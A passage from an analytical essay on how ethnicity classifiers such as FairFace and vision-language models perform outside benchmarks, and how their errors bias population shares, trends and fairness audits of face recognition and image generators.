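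Merging also hides differences between the merged groups. If one generator drew 300 Indian faces in every 1,000 and another drew 300 Latino ones, a study with an "Others" group would report the same share of "Others" for both. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect which groups are missing within "Others", although these groups make up a large part of the world's population and may face their own patterns of exclusion. They kept the merged group because they judged the separate counts too unreliable to publish.

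Kärkkäinen and Joo created the seven groups because they argued that leaving Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern people out of face datasets was a strong form of discrimination, and that social scientists needed labels for them. They split the census groups partly because the new ones "look clearly distinct". Their own results do not support this for Southeast Asian or Latino faces, since the classifier recognized only 37.6% and 24.7% of them, respectively, in the outside photographs. Listing a group makes it visible in the results, but its reported share may be badly wrong if most of its members receive another label.

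Khan and Fu object to broad categories. Many computer vision datasets use a scheme of Asian, Black, White and South Asian, which places billions of people under one label and hides the differences between them. The scheme also has no place for indigenous peoples of the Americas, and no obvious one for hundreds of millions of people in the Middle East and North Africa. By this argument, even seven groups are too few, although a longer list would make the classifier less accurate.

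Studies are also hard to compare because there is no standard way to merge categories. Kagan and colleagues counted Indian actors as Asian when they compared posters with the US population, because the census does. Wei and colleagues grouped Indian faces with Latino and Middle Eastern ones as "Others", and Maluleke and colleagues grouped them with everyone who is neither Black nor white. Indian people count toward the "Asian" share in the first study but not in the second, so the two shares could differ even if the same faces appeared in both.

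## Why do benchmark scores overstate precision in real use?

Researchers who use an ethnicity classifier usually justify it with one number, its accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of labelled test images. FairFace's number depends heavily on the benchmark:

| Test images | Groups on the list | FairFace's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated faces | 4 | 95.7% |
| Studio photographs | 4 | 90.0% |
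| Photographs from Twitter, the press and protests | 7 | 81.5% |
| Photographs from FairFace's own collection | 7 | 72% |
| Faces from children's books, mostly drawn | 4 | 40.5% |

The top figure comes from *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which tested FairFace on generated pictures whose intended race was known. The researchers left out Latino and Middle Eastern people because earlier studies had found that classifiers confuse them with other groups. They also counted FairFace as abstaining on the 2.5% of faces it labeled as something other than the four remaining groups. The 90.0% is from Wei and colleagues, who merged the same two groups into "Others".

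Longer lists of ethnic groups lower the score, but a benchmark average can also hide a group on which the classifier fails. The test pictures may closely resemble the training pictures, and the mix of groups in a benchmark rarely matches the mix in the pictures that researchers want to classify.

### A good average can hide a failing group

Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their classifier on three sets of photographs that they had not used to build FairFace. One had 5,000 faces from tweets sent in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, another had 8,000 from photographs posted by news organizations, and the last had 8,000 from protest pictures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled all the faces. The table shows the classifier's recall for each group and, in the last row, its overall accuracy.

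| | Twitter | Press | Protests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 89.9% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 92.8% |
| Black | 69.5% | 89.0% | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 70.5% | 88.6% | 70.2% | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.3% | 70.4% | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Indian | 49.2% | 69.1% | 64.9% | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 46.5% | 15.2% | 51.0% | 37.6% |
| Latino | 30.5% | 26.7% | 16.9% | 24.7% |
| All faces | 73.3% | 86.6% | 84.6% | 81.5% |

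The overall average is high mainly because so many of the people pictured are White. Judging by the published figures, about half of the Twitter faces and 60% to 70% of the others were White, so a program that always answered "White" would have scored about 60%. Counting the seven groups equally lowers FairFace's average from 81.5% to 64%. On the protest pictures, it classified only 16.9% of Latino faces correctly, close to the 14% expected from random guessing among seven groups.

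Accuracy also varies with the source of the pictures. It was 13 points lower on Twitter, where ordinary people post their own photographs, than on press pictures. The gap for Southeast Asian faces was larger, from 15% on press pictures to 51% on protest pictures, although the press figure may be based on few faces.

Kärkkäinen and Joo's evidence that FairFace is consistently accurate across races comes from gender classification, where accuracy differs by about one point between White and non-White people. When the classifier predicts race, the gap is 29 points, with 92.8% accuracy for White people and 63.9% for non-White people.

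FairFace is still better than the older alternatives. When Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same network on LFWA+, a mostly White set of newspaper faces, it recognized 96.9% of White faces but only 34.8% of non-White ones in photographs from outside its training data. A test on White faces alone would have ranked it above the FairFace model.

More training data did not help every group. When Kärkkäinen and Joo increased the training set from 9,000 FairFace pictures to about 87,000, overall accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.5% and recall for Middle Eastern faces rose from 54.4% to 74.2%. But recall for Latino faces, the group the classifier handled worst, fell from 28.1% to 24.7%, which suggests that the obstacle is the labels or the category itself.

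An average can also be wrong because someone copied the wrong number. HyperAI's leaderboard *Facial Attribute Classification On Fairface* lists FairFace's race accuracy as 93.7%. Kärkkäinen and Joo reported their results on existing datasets in separate tables for White and non-White faces, and race accuracy was 93.7% for White faces and 75.4% for non-White faces. The leaderboard's figures for age (59.7%) and gender (94.2%) also match the White table, so whoever compiled it probably copied a row from that table.

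The mistake is easy to miss because FairFace is the only model on the leaderboard with a race score. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), a study of bias in a large image collection, reports both figures with the correct groups. Even the 75.4% overstates the classifier's accuracy, because Kärkkäinen and Joo used only four groups for it to allow comparison with another dataset. A researcher who planned a seven-group study around the leaderboard's 93.7% would expect about 6 errors per 100 faces, but FairFace makes 28 on its own test set.

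### Test pictures resemble the training pictures

Developers usually make a test set by holding back some of the pictures they collected for training. The test pictures therefore come from the same websites as the training pictures, and the same pool of annotators labelled them under the same instructions. A classifier can score well on them by learning patterns in the collection that do not hold for other pictures.

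Kärkkäinen and Joo measured this by training one network design separately on three datasets and testing each version on all three. The table shows the results for non-White faces.

| Trained on | Tested on FairFace | Tested on UTKFace | Tested on LFWA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 75.4% | 80.1% | 96.0% |
| UTKFace | 69.3% | 83.9% | 88.7% |
| LFWA+ | 54.1% | 38.0% | 86.6% |

On non-White faces, the classifier trained on LFWA+ scored 86.6% on new pictures from its own collection and 38.0% on UTKFace. A user relying on the first score would have expected about 13 errors per 100 of these faces, but the classifier made 62 on UTKFace. Its accuracy on White faces was 96.1% on LFWA+ and 94.7% on UTKFace, so the drop from changing datasets was almost entirely on non-White faces.

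Scores do not always drop on unfamiliar pictures. The FairFace classifier did better on the other two datasets than on its own, and on LFWA+ it beat the classifier trained on LFWA+ by more than nine points. FairFace's pictures are harder, with more varied poses, lighting and people, and training on hard pictures prepares a classifier for easy ones. Comparing scores within a column of the table, where the test pictures stay the same, separates the effect of difficulty from the advantage of training on matching pictures. On UTKFace's pictures and on FairFace's, the classifier trained on the matching dataset scored highest. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues found a similar advantage of about 11 points when they retrained FairFace's design on a different collection.

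Pictures in real use are usually less familiar to a classifier than those in either kind of test. A study of adverts or film stills uses pictures that no dataset builder collected, and the researcher cannot tell from a benchmark whether they are more like those in LFWA+ or those in UTKFace.

Benchmarks also leave out the faces that are hardest to label. FairFace excludes faces on which its annotators kept disagreeing. The stricter filter in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* required three AI models and the caption to agree, and it removed a considerably larger share of some groups than of others.

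A study of films or adverts cannot discard ambiguous faces, because they are part of what it measures. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clear faces and 45% of ambiguous ones, and 15% of the faces in a set of adverts are ambiguous. Its accuracy would be 90% on a benchmark without ambiguous faces, but about 83% on the adverts. If ambiguous faces are more common in some groups, accuracy falls further for those groups.

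The photographs from Twitter, the press and protests avoid some of these problems because they come from different sources than FairFace's. But the workers who labelled them came from the same website as FairFace's annotators, so the 81.5% figure is still weak evidence about agreement with observers elsewhere.

### Real pictures are rarely balanced

A group's recall stays the same however many members of other groups are present. Its precision does not, because every group can add wrong labels to the total:

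precision for group A = (base rate of A × recall for A) ÷ (sum over all groups of base rate × share of that group labelled A)

The sum includes group A itself. For every other group, the share labelled A is a rate of false assignment.

Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of a group's members and wrongly gives the group's label to 3% of everyone else. In a balanced test of 10,000 images from four groups, 2,500 images show the group's members, and the classifier labels 2,250 of them correctly. It also gives the label to 225 of the other 7,500 images. Of the 2,475 images given the label, 2,250 are correct, so precision is 91%.

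Now suppose the group makes up 2% of the images. The classifier correctly labels 180 of its 200 members and wrongly labels 294 of the other 9,800. Only 180 of the 474 people it assigns to the group belong there, so precision is 38%, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed. At these rates, precision drops below 50% once the group's share falls below about 3.2%.

The same calculation works for a real model. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* gives the recall and precision of its retrained PaliGemma, the study's most accurate seven-group classifier, for each group in the FairFace test. Each group made up between 11% and 19% of the test images. Recall, precision and the number of faces in each group give the rate of false assignment, which can be used to calculate what precision would be if a group made up only 2% of the images.

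| Group | Recall | Share of other faces given this label | Precision in the test | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 91% | 1.9% | 89% | 50% |
| Middle Eastern | 72% | 3.0% | 75% | 33% |
| Indian | 79% | 3.6% | 78% | 31% |
| East Asian | 80% | 4.2% | 76% | 28% |
| White | 81% | 5.1% | 79% | 25% |
| Southeast Asian | 66% | 4.6% | 68% | 23% |
| Latino | 58% | 5.9% | 63% | 17% |

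The same arithmetic raises precision for majority groups. If 80% of the images showed White people, the model's precision for "White" would be about 98%. A researcher who spot-checked the most common label in such a collection would find few errors, even though most of the rare labels would be wrong.

The last column assumes that the rate of false assignment stays the same when the mix of other faces changes. In practice it will change, because a classifier confuses particular groups with each other. For example, if 5% of the faces in a collection are East Asian, a classifier might recognize 80% of them but also label 25% of Southeast Asian faces and 0.5% of all other faces as East Asian. If Southeast Asian people make up 1% of the collection, precision for "East Asian" is 85%. If they make up 20%, it is 43%. The formula therefore needs a separate term for every group, and a benchmark that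 publishes only one precision figure per label does not provide enough information to predict either result.

Unbalanced tests show how benchmark scores can overstate precision. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,790 composite pictures, each showing four people's faces cut out of UTKFace images and placed side by side on a black background. Overall accuracy was 83%, and precision was between 88% and 94% for White, Black, Asian and Indian faces. For the remaining group, which combined Latino and Middle Eastern people, recall was 62% and precision was 32%.

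That group makes up only about 7% of UTKFace, and the figures imply that GPT-4o gave one of the group's labels to roughly 10% of everyone else. If all five groups had been equally common, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of about 61%. Part of the shortfall may also come from UTKFace's labels, because observers often disagree about whether a person is White or Latino.

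*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) describes the problem in a real audit, where the classifier labelled more of the generated images Hispanic than either of two human raters did. The researchers call the classifier's results for Hispanic-labelled images especially unreliable.

### Do vision-language models do better?

Published scores for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are high but have the same weaknesses as the older scores. This is true even though the models learn from more varied pictures than FairFace's and a user can change the list of groups by rewriting the question.

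*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports the highest score, 95.84% on four groups. That score came from a small conventional classifier trained on embeddings from a small version of DeepSeek-VL2, a Chinese open model, so it doesn't measure how accurately DeepSeek-VL2 itself answers questions about ethnicity.

The test set was also far from balanced. In the celebrity collection it was drawn from, 76% of the people belong to a group called "Caucasian Latin", so a classifier that always chose this group would score about 76%. Three of the five kinds of classifier scored exactly 76.00% when they used embeddings from the Segment Anything Model, a model built to outline objects, presumably because they always chose the majority group. If the best classifier was right on 99% of the majority group, its accuracy on the other three groups together would be about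 86%. The name "Caucasian Latin" also shows that White and Latino people share one category, so the test leaves out one of the hardest distinctions for classifiers.

*Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) reports that extra training on FairFace pictures raised PaliGemma's score on six FairFace groups from 68.1% to 81.1%, a gain of 13 points. On UTKFace, whose pictures show whole or upper bodies with cluttered backgrounds, the same training raised the score from 87.1% to 88.3%, a gain of only 1.2 points.

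UTKFace left less room for improvement, but training on FairFace also removed a smaller share of the errors there, about 9% compared with about 40% on FairFace. Much of what the model learned was evidently specific to FairFace's pictures and labels.

### Tight and loose crops

*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (September 2026) compared nine open models on 1,988 FairFace pictures, 284 from each of seven groups. It used a tight crop of each picture, in which the face fills most of the frame, and a loose crop that also shows hair, clothing and some of the background. Each cell gives accuracy on the tight crop, then on the loose one.

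| Model | All faces | Latino | Southeast Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 62% → 69% | 50% → 54% | 19% → 42% | 82% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63% → 68% | 21% → 39% | 36% → 51% | 87% → 84% |
| Dream-VL | 64% → 68% | 43% → 52% | 32% → 36% | 79% → 79% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56% → 60% | 24% → 52% | 8% → 20% | 80% → 62% |
| Dimple | 48% → 60% | 3% → 25% | 11% → 34% | 86% → 79% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | 41% → 51% | 0% → 6% | 1% → 23% | 64% → 78% |
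| LaViDa-Dream | 41% → 49% | 1% → 12% | 5% → 5% | 56% → 62% |
| LLaDA-V | 36% → 47% | 5% → 23% | 40% → 52% | 62% → 57% |
| MMaDA | 23% → 24% | 0% → 2% | 0% → 0% | 49% → 35% |

With 284 faces per group, each group's score can be off by about six points in either direction. None of the models reached the 72% that FairFace's own classifier, a much smaller network, scores on the full test set. The averages hide low scores for the same groups as before. With the tight crop, InternVL2.5 recognized 93% of Black faces and 91% of East Asian ones, but only 19% of Southeast Asian ones.

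Loose crops raised every model's overall score. The gains were mostly on groups that the models had classified poorly, and most models became less accurate on White faces. LLaVA-1.5 gained 27 points on Latino faces and lost nearly 18 on White ones. A plausible explanation is that it changed some labels from White on the tight crop to Latino once it could use the surroundings, correctly in some cases and wrongly in others. MMaDA gained 24 points on East Asian faces but lost about as much on Indian and White faces combined, so its overall score barely moved. The researchers interpret the East Asian gain as a sign of substantial reliance on background cues.

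A higher score on loose crops does not mean a model will be more reliable in use. FairFace's sampling by country links ethnic group to place, so the streets, shops and clothes in its pictures are clues to the label. In an advert or film, a designer chooses the setting, so a model that has learned to associate market stalls with Southeast Asia could give a White actor a different label in front of one. The loose crop adds hair and clothing as well as background, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

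### Refusals

In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, some commercial vision-language models initially declined to name a race, and one still declined after the researchers changed the question.

Refusal rates vary widely between models. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) asked models to describe, in their own words, the ethnic and cultural background of people in FairFace pictures. Three sizes of LLaVA-1.6 refused 31%, 26% and 47% of the time, while two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2 refused 81.1% and 95.0%.

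A model can score very well on the pictures it labels while leaving most pictures unlabeled. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of classifying people by their names, distinguishes conditional accuracy, the share of correct labels among the cases that received one, from total accuracy, the share of all cases labeled correctly. A model that refuses 47% of pictures and is right on 90% of the rest has a conditional accuracy of 90% and a total accuracy of 48%.

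In *Who Gets Counted?*, every rewording of the question that reduced refusals also reduced accuracy on the images the models did answer, as one would expect if the models had been refusing the harder cases. Accuracy figures are therefore not comparable between a model that answers everything and one that often declines, even on the same images.

Refusal also depends on the form of the question. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) showed eight models faces from UTKFace and asked multiple-choice questions that cannot be answered from a face, such as whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. "Cannot tell" was one of the options. The smaller Llama 3.2 model, which refused 81.1% of the requests for a description, chose a different answer 99% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so 6.9% of the time. These questions concerned jobs and character, not ethnicity, but the Llama result shows that a model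 that often refuses in free text may almost never choose an abstain option from a list. Most studies of automated face classification use a list because they need labels they can count.

### Newer models and the limits of the labels

There seems to be no published test of the newest frontier models on labelled faces, and they may do better than the open models above. The closest evidence is from *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), which asked thirty-five models to infer the race of American voters from their names and compared the answers with voter records. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the strongest, was right for 83.8% of voters in Florida and 83.5% in North Carolina when also given their location. Newer releases were not reliably better than older ones. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna both scored below GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in all four states tested.

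Longer reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a balanced sample White and was right for 33% of the voters, compared with 73% when reasoning was switched off. A model that guesses the largest group whenever it is unsure will score well on a mostly White sample and badly on a balanced one, and face benchmarks would have the same problem.

FairFace scores measure agreement with FairFace's annotators, and *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* recommends reading its own accuracy figures this way. The paper argues that ambiguous labels cannot explain the worst failures, because the two LaViDa models share a training pipeline but mislabelled the same groups in different ways. This argument is convincing for a model that recognizes 1% of Southeast Asian faces, but much less so for a gap of a few points between good models, since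 two people who sorted pictures into similar groups for *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* also disagreed often.

Training on FairFace's labels gives a model an advantage on FairFace's test that has nothing to do with seeing faces better. The retrained PaliGemma learned from about 65,000 pictures how FairFace's annotators distinguished White from Latino faces, or East Asian from Southeast Asian ones. GPT-4o was not retrained on those labels, so part of PaliGemma's lead of nearly eight points over it on seven groups probably comes from having learned how the annotators label. That lead could shrink or even reverse on a test labeled by other observers or by the people in the photographs.

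## How do classification errors distort social statistics?

Most studies that use an ethnicity classifier add up thousands of labels to estimate a group's share of the faces, a trend over time or a gap between groups. Mistakes in opposite directions offset each other when the labels are added up, so the distortion depends on which groups lose faces and which gain them. An error-prone classifier therefore sometimes gives a nearly correct share, while a very accurate one can give a misleading result if its few mistakes mostly go in one direction.

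### Shares

A group's measured share includes its own members whom the classifier recognizes and everyone else who wrongly receives its label:

measured share of group A = sum over all groups of (base rate × share of that group labelled A)

Kagan and colleagues tested FairFace's four-group model on 40 actors. It labeled one of the ten Black actors and three of the ten Indian actors White, and made no other mistakes. The table applies those error rates to a pool of actors that is 80% White, 10% Black, 5% Asian and 5% Indian.

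| Group | True share | Lost to "White" | Gained | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | none | 2.5 points | 82.5% |
| Black | 10% | 1 point | none | 9% |
| Asian | 5% | none | none | 5% |
| Indian | 5% | 1.5 points | none | 3.5% |

The model labels 97.5% of this pool correctly, but it misses almost a third of the Indian actors. It overstates the White share by only 2.5 points, which few readers would notice. The same few mistakes affect a much larger fraction of the Indian actors because there are far fewer of them.

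The error rates are also uncertain because the test had only ten actors per group. Seven correct labels out of ten are compatible with a true recall of about 35% to 93%, so a measured Indian share of 3.5% could correspond to a true share of roughly 4% to 10%.

Leaving a group out of the category scheme adds a larger error. Suppose 10 of the pool's 80 percentage points of White actors are really Latino, and the model labels 80% of Latino actors White and 20% Indian. The measured White share is then 80.5%, against a true share of 70%. The measured Indian share is 5.5%, closer to the true 5% than before, but more than a third of the actors counted in it are Latino.

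Systems that decline to label some people also distort group shares when they skip some groups more often than others. *Who Gets Counted?* compared tools that infer race from names with voters' own answers. Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, left 75% of Black voters without a label, along with 67.5% of White, 29.4% of Asian and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Black voters were a quarter of the sample. If the other three groups were equal in size, Black voters would be only 12% of the people with a label, even if every label was right.

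### Trends

Errors that stay the same over time do little harm to a trend. With two groups, the change in the measured share is:

measured change = (recall − rate of false assignment) × true change

If a classifier recognizes 90% of a group and wrongly includes 3% of everyone else, a true rise of 10 percentage points in the group's share appears as 8.7 points. The measured change has the right direction but is slightly too small.

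Classification errors that change over time can create a false trend or hide a real one. Suppose a group makes up 5% of actors in every decade, and the classifier never gives the group's label to anyone else. If the classifier recognizes 50% of the group's members in old photographs and 70% in newer color ones, the measured share rises from 2.5% to 3.5%, a 40% increase, even though the true share never changed. If the true share had instead fallen from 7% to 5%, the measured share would have been 3.5% in both periods, hiding the decline.

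Many studies of media cover periods in which photography changed greatly. Older pictures are more often gray, faded or small, and illustrators' use of color also changed. Adukia and colleagues defend their children's-book study on the grounds that a classifier's errors are consistent between collections. Because images changed over time, that claim needs a check for each period as well as for each collection.

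### Which findings about film posters survive?

Scimex's *Film posters are getting closer to reflecting the diverse population*, a news release on the journal version of the poster study, reports that the White share of actors on posters fell from more than 90% in 1960 to 77% in 2020, so the share of all other groups rose from less than 10% to 23%. For changing errors to explain the whole rise, the model would have had to recognize non-White actors less than half as often in 1960 as in 2020. In the 40-actor test, it labeled 26 of the 30 non-White actors (87%) as non-White. If that rate applies to 2020, the rate for actors of the 1960s would have to be below about 38%. That seems unlikely for color portraits, and Kagan and colleagues had discarded the grayscale ones. The decline in the White share is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

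The study's design also makes its recent trends more reliable. The labels come from profile photographs, so an actor who appeared on posters in both 2010 and 2021 has the same label in both years. According to Scimex, the share of Black actors doubled between those years, to 17.5%. Classification errors could produce a doubling only if they differed greatly between two overlapping generations of actors, so this finding is probably sound.

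Figures for older films are less reliable, because Kagan and colleagues had trouble predicting race in black-and-white films. Film noir, a mostly black-and-white genre, has the highest White share of any genre in the study, 98%. The casts of these films were overwhelmingly White, but if half of the non-White actors were missed, their true share would be 4% rather than 2%. Comparisons between film noir and westerns, at 94% White, are therefore not reliable.

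The claim that posters from 2020 and 2021 nearly match the US population is the most at risk, because it depends on each group's exact share and on the population figures used for comparison. The four-group model has no Latino category. The US census asks about Hispanic origin separately from race, and many Hispanic Americans describe their race as White. The Census Bureau estimates that in 2021 about 76% of Americans were White, including those who are Hispanic, and about 59% were non-Hispanic White. A White share of 77% on posters is close to the first figure but 1.3 times the second.

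The preprint seems to use a third figure for the White share of the population. It puts a White share of 79% at 1.14 times the population share, which implies a benchmark of about 69%, and 77% is still 11% too high against that. The result doesn't look balanced for Black actors either. Black people made up about 14% of the population in the same Census Bureau estimates, so they are over-represented at 17.5% of poster faces. The published abstract says only that recent posters are approaching the population's composition, which is easier to defend than the preprint's "perfectly balanced".

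*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) applied a classifier with more categories, including Latino, to the casts of 12,907 American films and produced very different results. White actors' share of roles fell from 85.44% in 1996 to 56.19% in 2023. In 2023, Black actors held 15.43% of roles and Asian actors 6.65%, which leaves about 22% for all other groups, including Latino actors.

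The category scheme does not explain the whole difference between 56% and 77%, because the years also differ and posters mostly show leading actors, who are more often White. The 56% figure is also not necessarily closer to the truth, because "Latino" has been the least reliable label in tests of classifiers with more categories. But the comparison shows how much the missing category could change the result. If a four-group model had labeled even half of that 22% "White", the White share would have been 67%.

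Findings about prominence are more reliable than findings about population balance. White actors' faces measured 25% larger on average than those of other actors, and were closer to the center of the poster. In the test, all of the model's mistakes were non-White actors classified as White. Such mistakes add smaller faces to the White group and reduce the measured difference, so the true difference is probably a little larger than 25%.

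The model classified 9.2% of actors in the top three places of the cast list as minority, and 16.2% of those in places four to twelve. If it recognized 87% of minority actors at both levels, the true figures would be 10.6% and 18.7%, and minority actors would still be about 1.8 times as common in the lower places.

### Gaps between groups

A fairness audit checks whether a system works equally well for everyone. For example, an auditor of a face recognition program sorts people into groups and compares the program's success rates across them. When a classifier does the sorting, its mistakes affect the comparison. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues calculated the size of this effect.

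Consider everyone whom the classifier labels B. Some really belong to B and others belong to other groups. Each true group contributes people in proportion to its base rate times the share of its members labelled B. If the contributed people succeed as often as the rest of their true group, the measured success rate is a weighted average:

measured success rate for B = sum over all groups of (base rate × share labelled B × success rate) ÷ share of all people labelled B

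Subtracting B's true success rate removes the contribution of B's own members and leaves the error:

bias for B = sum over the other groups of (base rate × share labelled B × (their success rate − B's success rate)) ÷ share of all people labelled B

The bias is zero if nobody from another group receives the label, or if all groups succeed equally often. It is large when many people from other groups receive the label and their success rates differ greatly from the group's own.

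Suppose 900 of 1,000 people belong to group A and 100 to group B. A program succeeds for 95% of A and 80% of B, a gap of 15 points. An image classifier labels 3% of A as B and 10% of B as A.

- The 883 people labelled A are 873 members of A and 10 of B. Their success rate is 94.8%.
- The 117 people labelled B are 90 members of B and 27 of A. Their success rate is 83.5%.

The measured gap is 11.4 points instead of 15. Nearly all of the error comes from the smaller group, where the 27 outsiders raise the success rate by 3.5 points. The 10 outsiders among the 883 people labelled A lower that group's rate by less than 0.2 points.

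With two groups, the formula reduces to one that uses only precision:

measured gap = true gap × (precision for A + precision for B − 1)

Precision here is 99% for A and 77% for B, so the measured gap is 76% of the true one. As a group becomes rarer, its precision falls, so the measured gap shrinks. In the table, only the size of group B changes, while the two error rates and the true gap of 15 points stay the same.

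| Group B's share of the people | Classifier's accuracy | Precision for B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.5% | 97% | 13.1 points |
| 10% | 96.3% | 77% | 11.4 points |
| 2% | 96.9% | 38% | 5.7 points |

Accuracy goes up as the estimate of the gap gets worse. In the last row, the classifier labels about 97% of people correctly, but the audit finds little more than a third of the real gap. If the labels were random, the precision for each group would equal its base rate, the two would add up to 1, and the measured gap would be zero. An unreliable classifier therefore tends to make a biased system look fairer than it is.

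With more than two groups, classification errors can also create a gap between groups that a program treats equally well. For example, an audit might cover three groups of equal size, with the program succeeding for 90% of groups X and Y and 70% of group Z. If the classifier labels a fifth of Z as X, the measured success rate for X drops to 86.7%, which is 3.3 points below the rate for Y.

The same problem affects statistical models that include race as one variable among several. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) study regressions that use race inferred from names and addresses. They show that the estimate for each inferred group is a weighted mixture of the true effects of several groups, which pulls estimated gaps toward the majority group even when most labels are right. Their data are insurance prices in North Carolina, but the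 mathematics applies to any audit that uses group labels that are systematically wrong for some people.

### When bad light affects both systems

Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues state that the formula rests on an assumption. Within each true group, the audited face recognition program must succeed equally often for people the classifier labels correctly and people it mislabels.

Errors in ethnicity labels from face images are probably not independent of the outcome being measured, because the conditions that can change a label also make other face software fail, as Dooley and colleagues found with face detectors in dim light. If dark photographs cause errors in both the ethnicity classifier and the program under audit, the mislabelled people will include an unusually high number of the program's failures.

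In the earlier example, the true success rates were 95% for group A and 80% for group B, and the mislabelling rates were 3% and 10%. Suppose the groups and these rates stay the same, but most mislabelled people were photographed in dim light, so the program succeeds for only 60% of the mislabelled members of A and 50% of the mislabelled members of B. Its success rate for correctly labelled people must then be slightly above their group's average. The success rate becomes 95.6% for people labelled A and 77.9% for people labelled B, a measured gap of 17.6 points.

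The classifier made as many mistakes as before, but the audit now overstates the gap instead of understating it. The 27 members of A labeled B are no longer typical of A. They include many of A's failures, which lowers B's measured rate.

The same mechanism can produce an apparent gap where none exists. If the program succeeds for 90% of each group overall, and for 60% of the mislabelled people in both, the measured success rates would be 90.6% for A and 85.6% for B, making the program appear five points worse for B.

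Other kinds of audit suggest that this is a practical problem. Xin and colleagues found that errors in race inferred from names and addresses varied with a neighborhood's racial and economic makeup, and were still related to insurance prices after statistical controls. As a result, estimated gaps could be smaller or larger than those based on people's own answers. They also cite mortgage studies in which inferred race overstated gaps and others in which it understated them. An auditor who knows only the classifier's error rates therefore cannot tell whether a measured gap is too large or too small.

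### Audits of image generators

Auditors of image generators typically create many pictures from a neutral prompt, classify them, and compare each group's share with equal representation or with its share of a population.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested how accurate such audits are. They took about 9,000 pictures from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text prompts. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled the pictures. The researchers treated those labels as the truth and ran classifiers on the same pictures. The study covered gender and black hair, not ethnicity. The table shows some of the gender results.

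| Pictures | Classifier's average accuracy | True share of women | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 97% | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 86% | 64.2% | 53.2% |
| Stable Diffusion, prompt with "an individual" | 98.7% | 18.6% | 20.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, prompt with "a person" | 98.7% | 54.8% | 55.6% |

The classifier with 86% accuracy made a generator that draws nearly two women for every man look almost balanced. The Stable Diffusion rows use a single, very accurate classifier, but its error is still twice as large for one prompt as for the other. It labelled 2.5% of men as women but only 0.2% of women as men. Men were 81% of the pictures for "an individual", so about two percentage points of the pictures were wrongly counted as women, and almost none were wrongly counted as men. The measured share of women is 9% higher than the true share of 18.6%.

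Teo and colleagues conclude that some published progress in making generators fairer may be an artifact of measurement. One method had reported a relative improvement of 2.35%, and two later ones reported 0.75% or less over that method, all smaller than the 5% error of the best classifier on StyleGAN2. The warning is fair but too strong for comparisons that use the same classifier throughout. If the classifier makes the same errors on both generators' pictures, most of the error cancels when the two are compared, as it does in a trend with stable errors. The improvements are in doubt if the new method also changes how the faces look, because the error rates may then change too.

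Ethnicity audits use less accurate labels and divide the pictures among more groups. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* gave three generators 150 prompts, such as "A person from Baltimore", and made 100 pictures per prompt with each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the race of each face. The researchers compared the labels with census data using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares and ranges from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no overlap).

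Classification errors alone can push this distance above zero. If a generator reproduced the 80/10/5/5 pool exactly, FairFace's four-group model would classify the images as 82.5%, 9%, 5% and 3.5%, giving a distance of 0.025. In the audit, Flux Schnell scored 0.310, Imagen 4 Fast 0.312 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo 0.452. The first two are too close to rank, but the gap between them and the third is probably too large to come from labelling errors.

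The direction of a classifier's errors helps to sort the audit's other findings. Gemini used the label "Hispanic" more often than the human raters did, often for people who looked White to them. If it leans the same way for all three generators, the results read as follows:

- Imagen 4 Fast drew too many Hispanic people for prompts that named a place. This finding is at risk, because Gemini's extra labels could have caused it.
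- Stable Diffusion drew too few Hispanic people for every kind of prompt. This is probably true, since Gemini's errors work against it.
- Imagen 4 Fast drew 20% too many White people for prompts that named an occupation. This is also probably true, and the real excess may be larger.

Very large differences can survive considerable classification error. Wei and colleagues audited eight image generators and found that adding "disgusted" to the prompt raised the average White share from 49.0% to 81.4% and cut the Asian share from 26.3% to 2.1%. The FairFace classifier almost never confused Asian and White faces under any emotion, so most of the shift from Asian to White faces must come from the generators.

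FairFace classified no faces as Black in 1,000 neutral pictures from the generator SANA. Even if it recognized only half of Black faces, their true share would very likely be below 0.6%.

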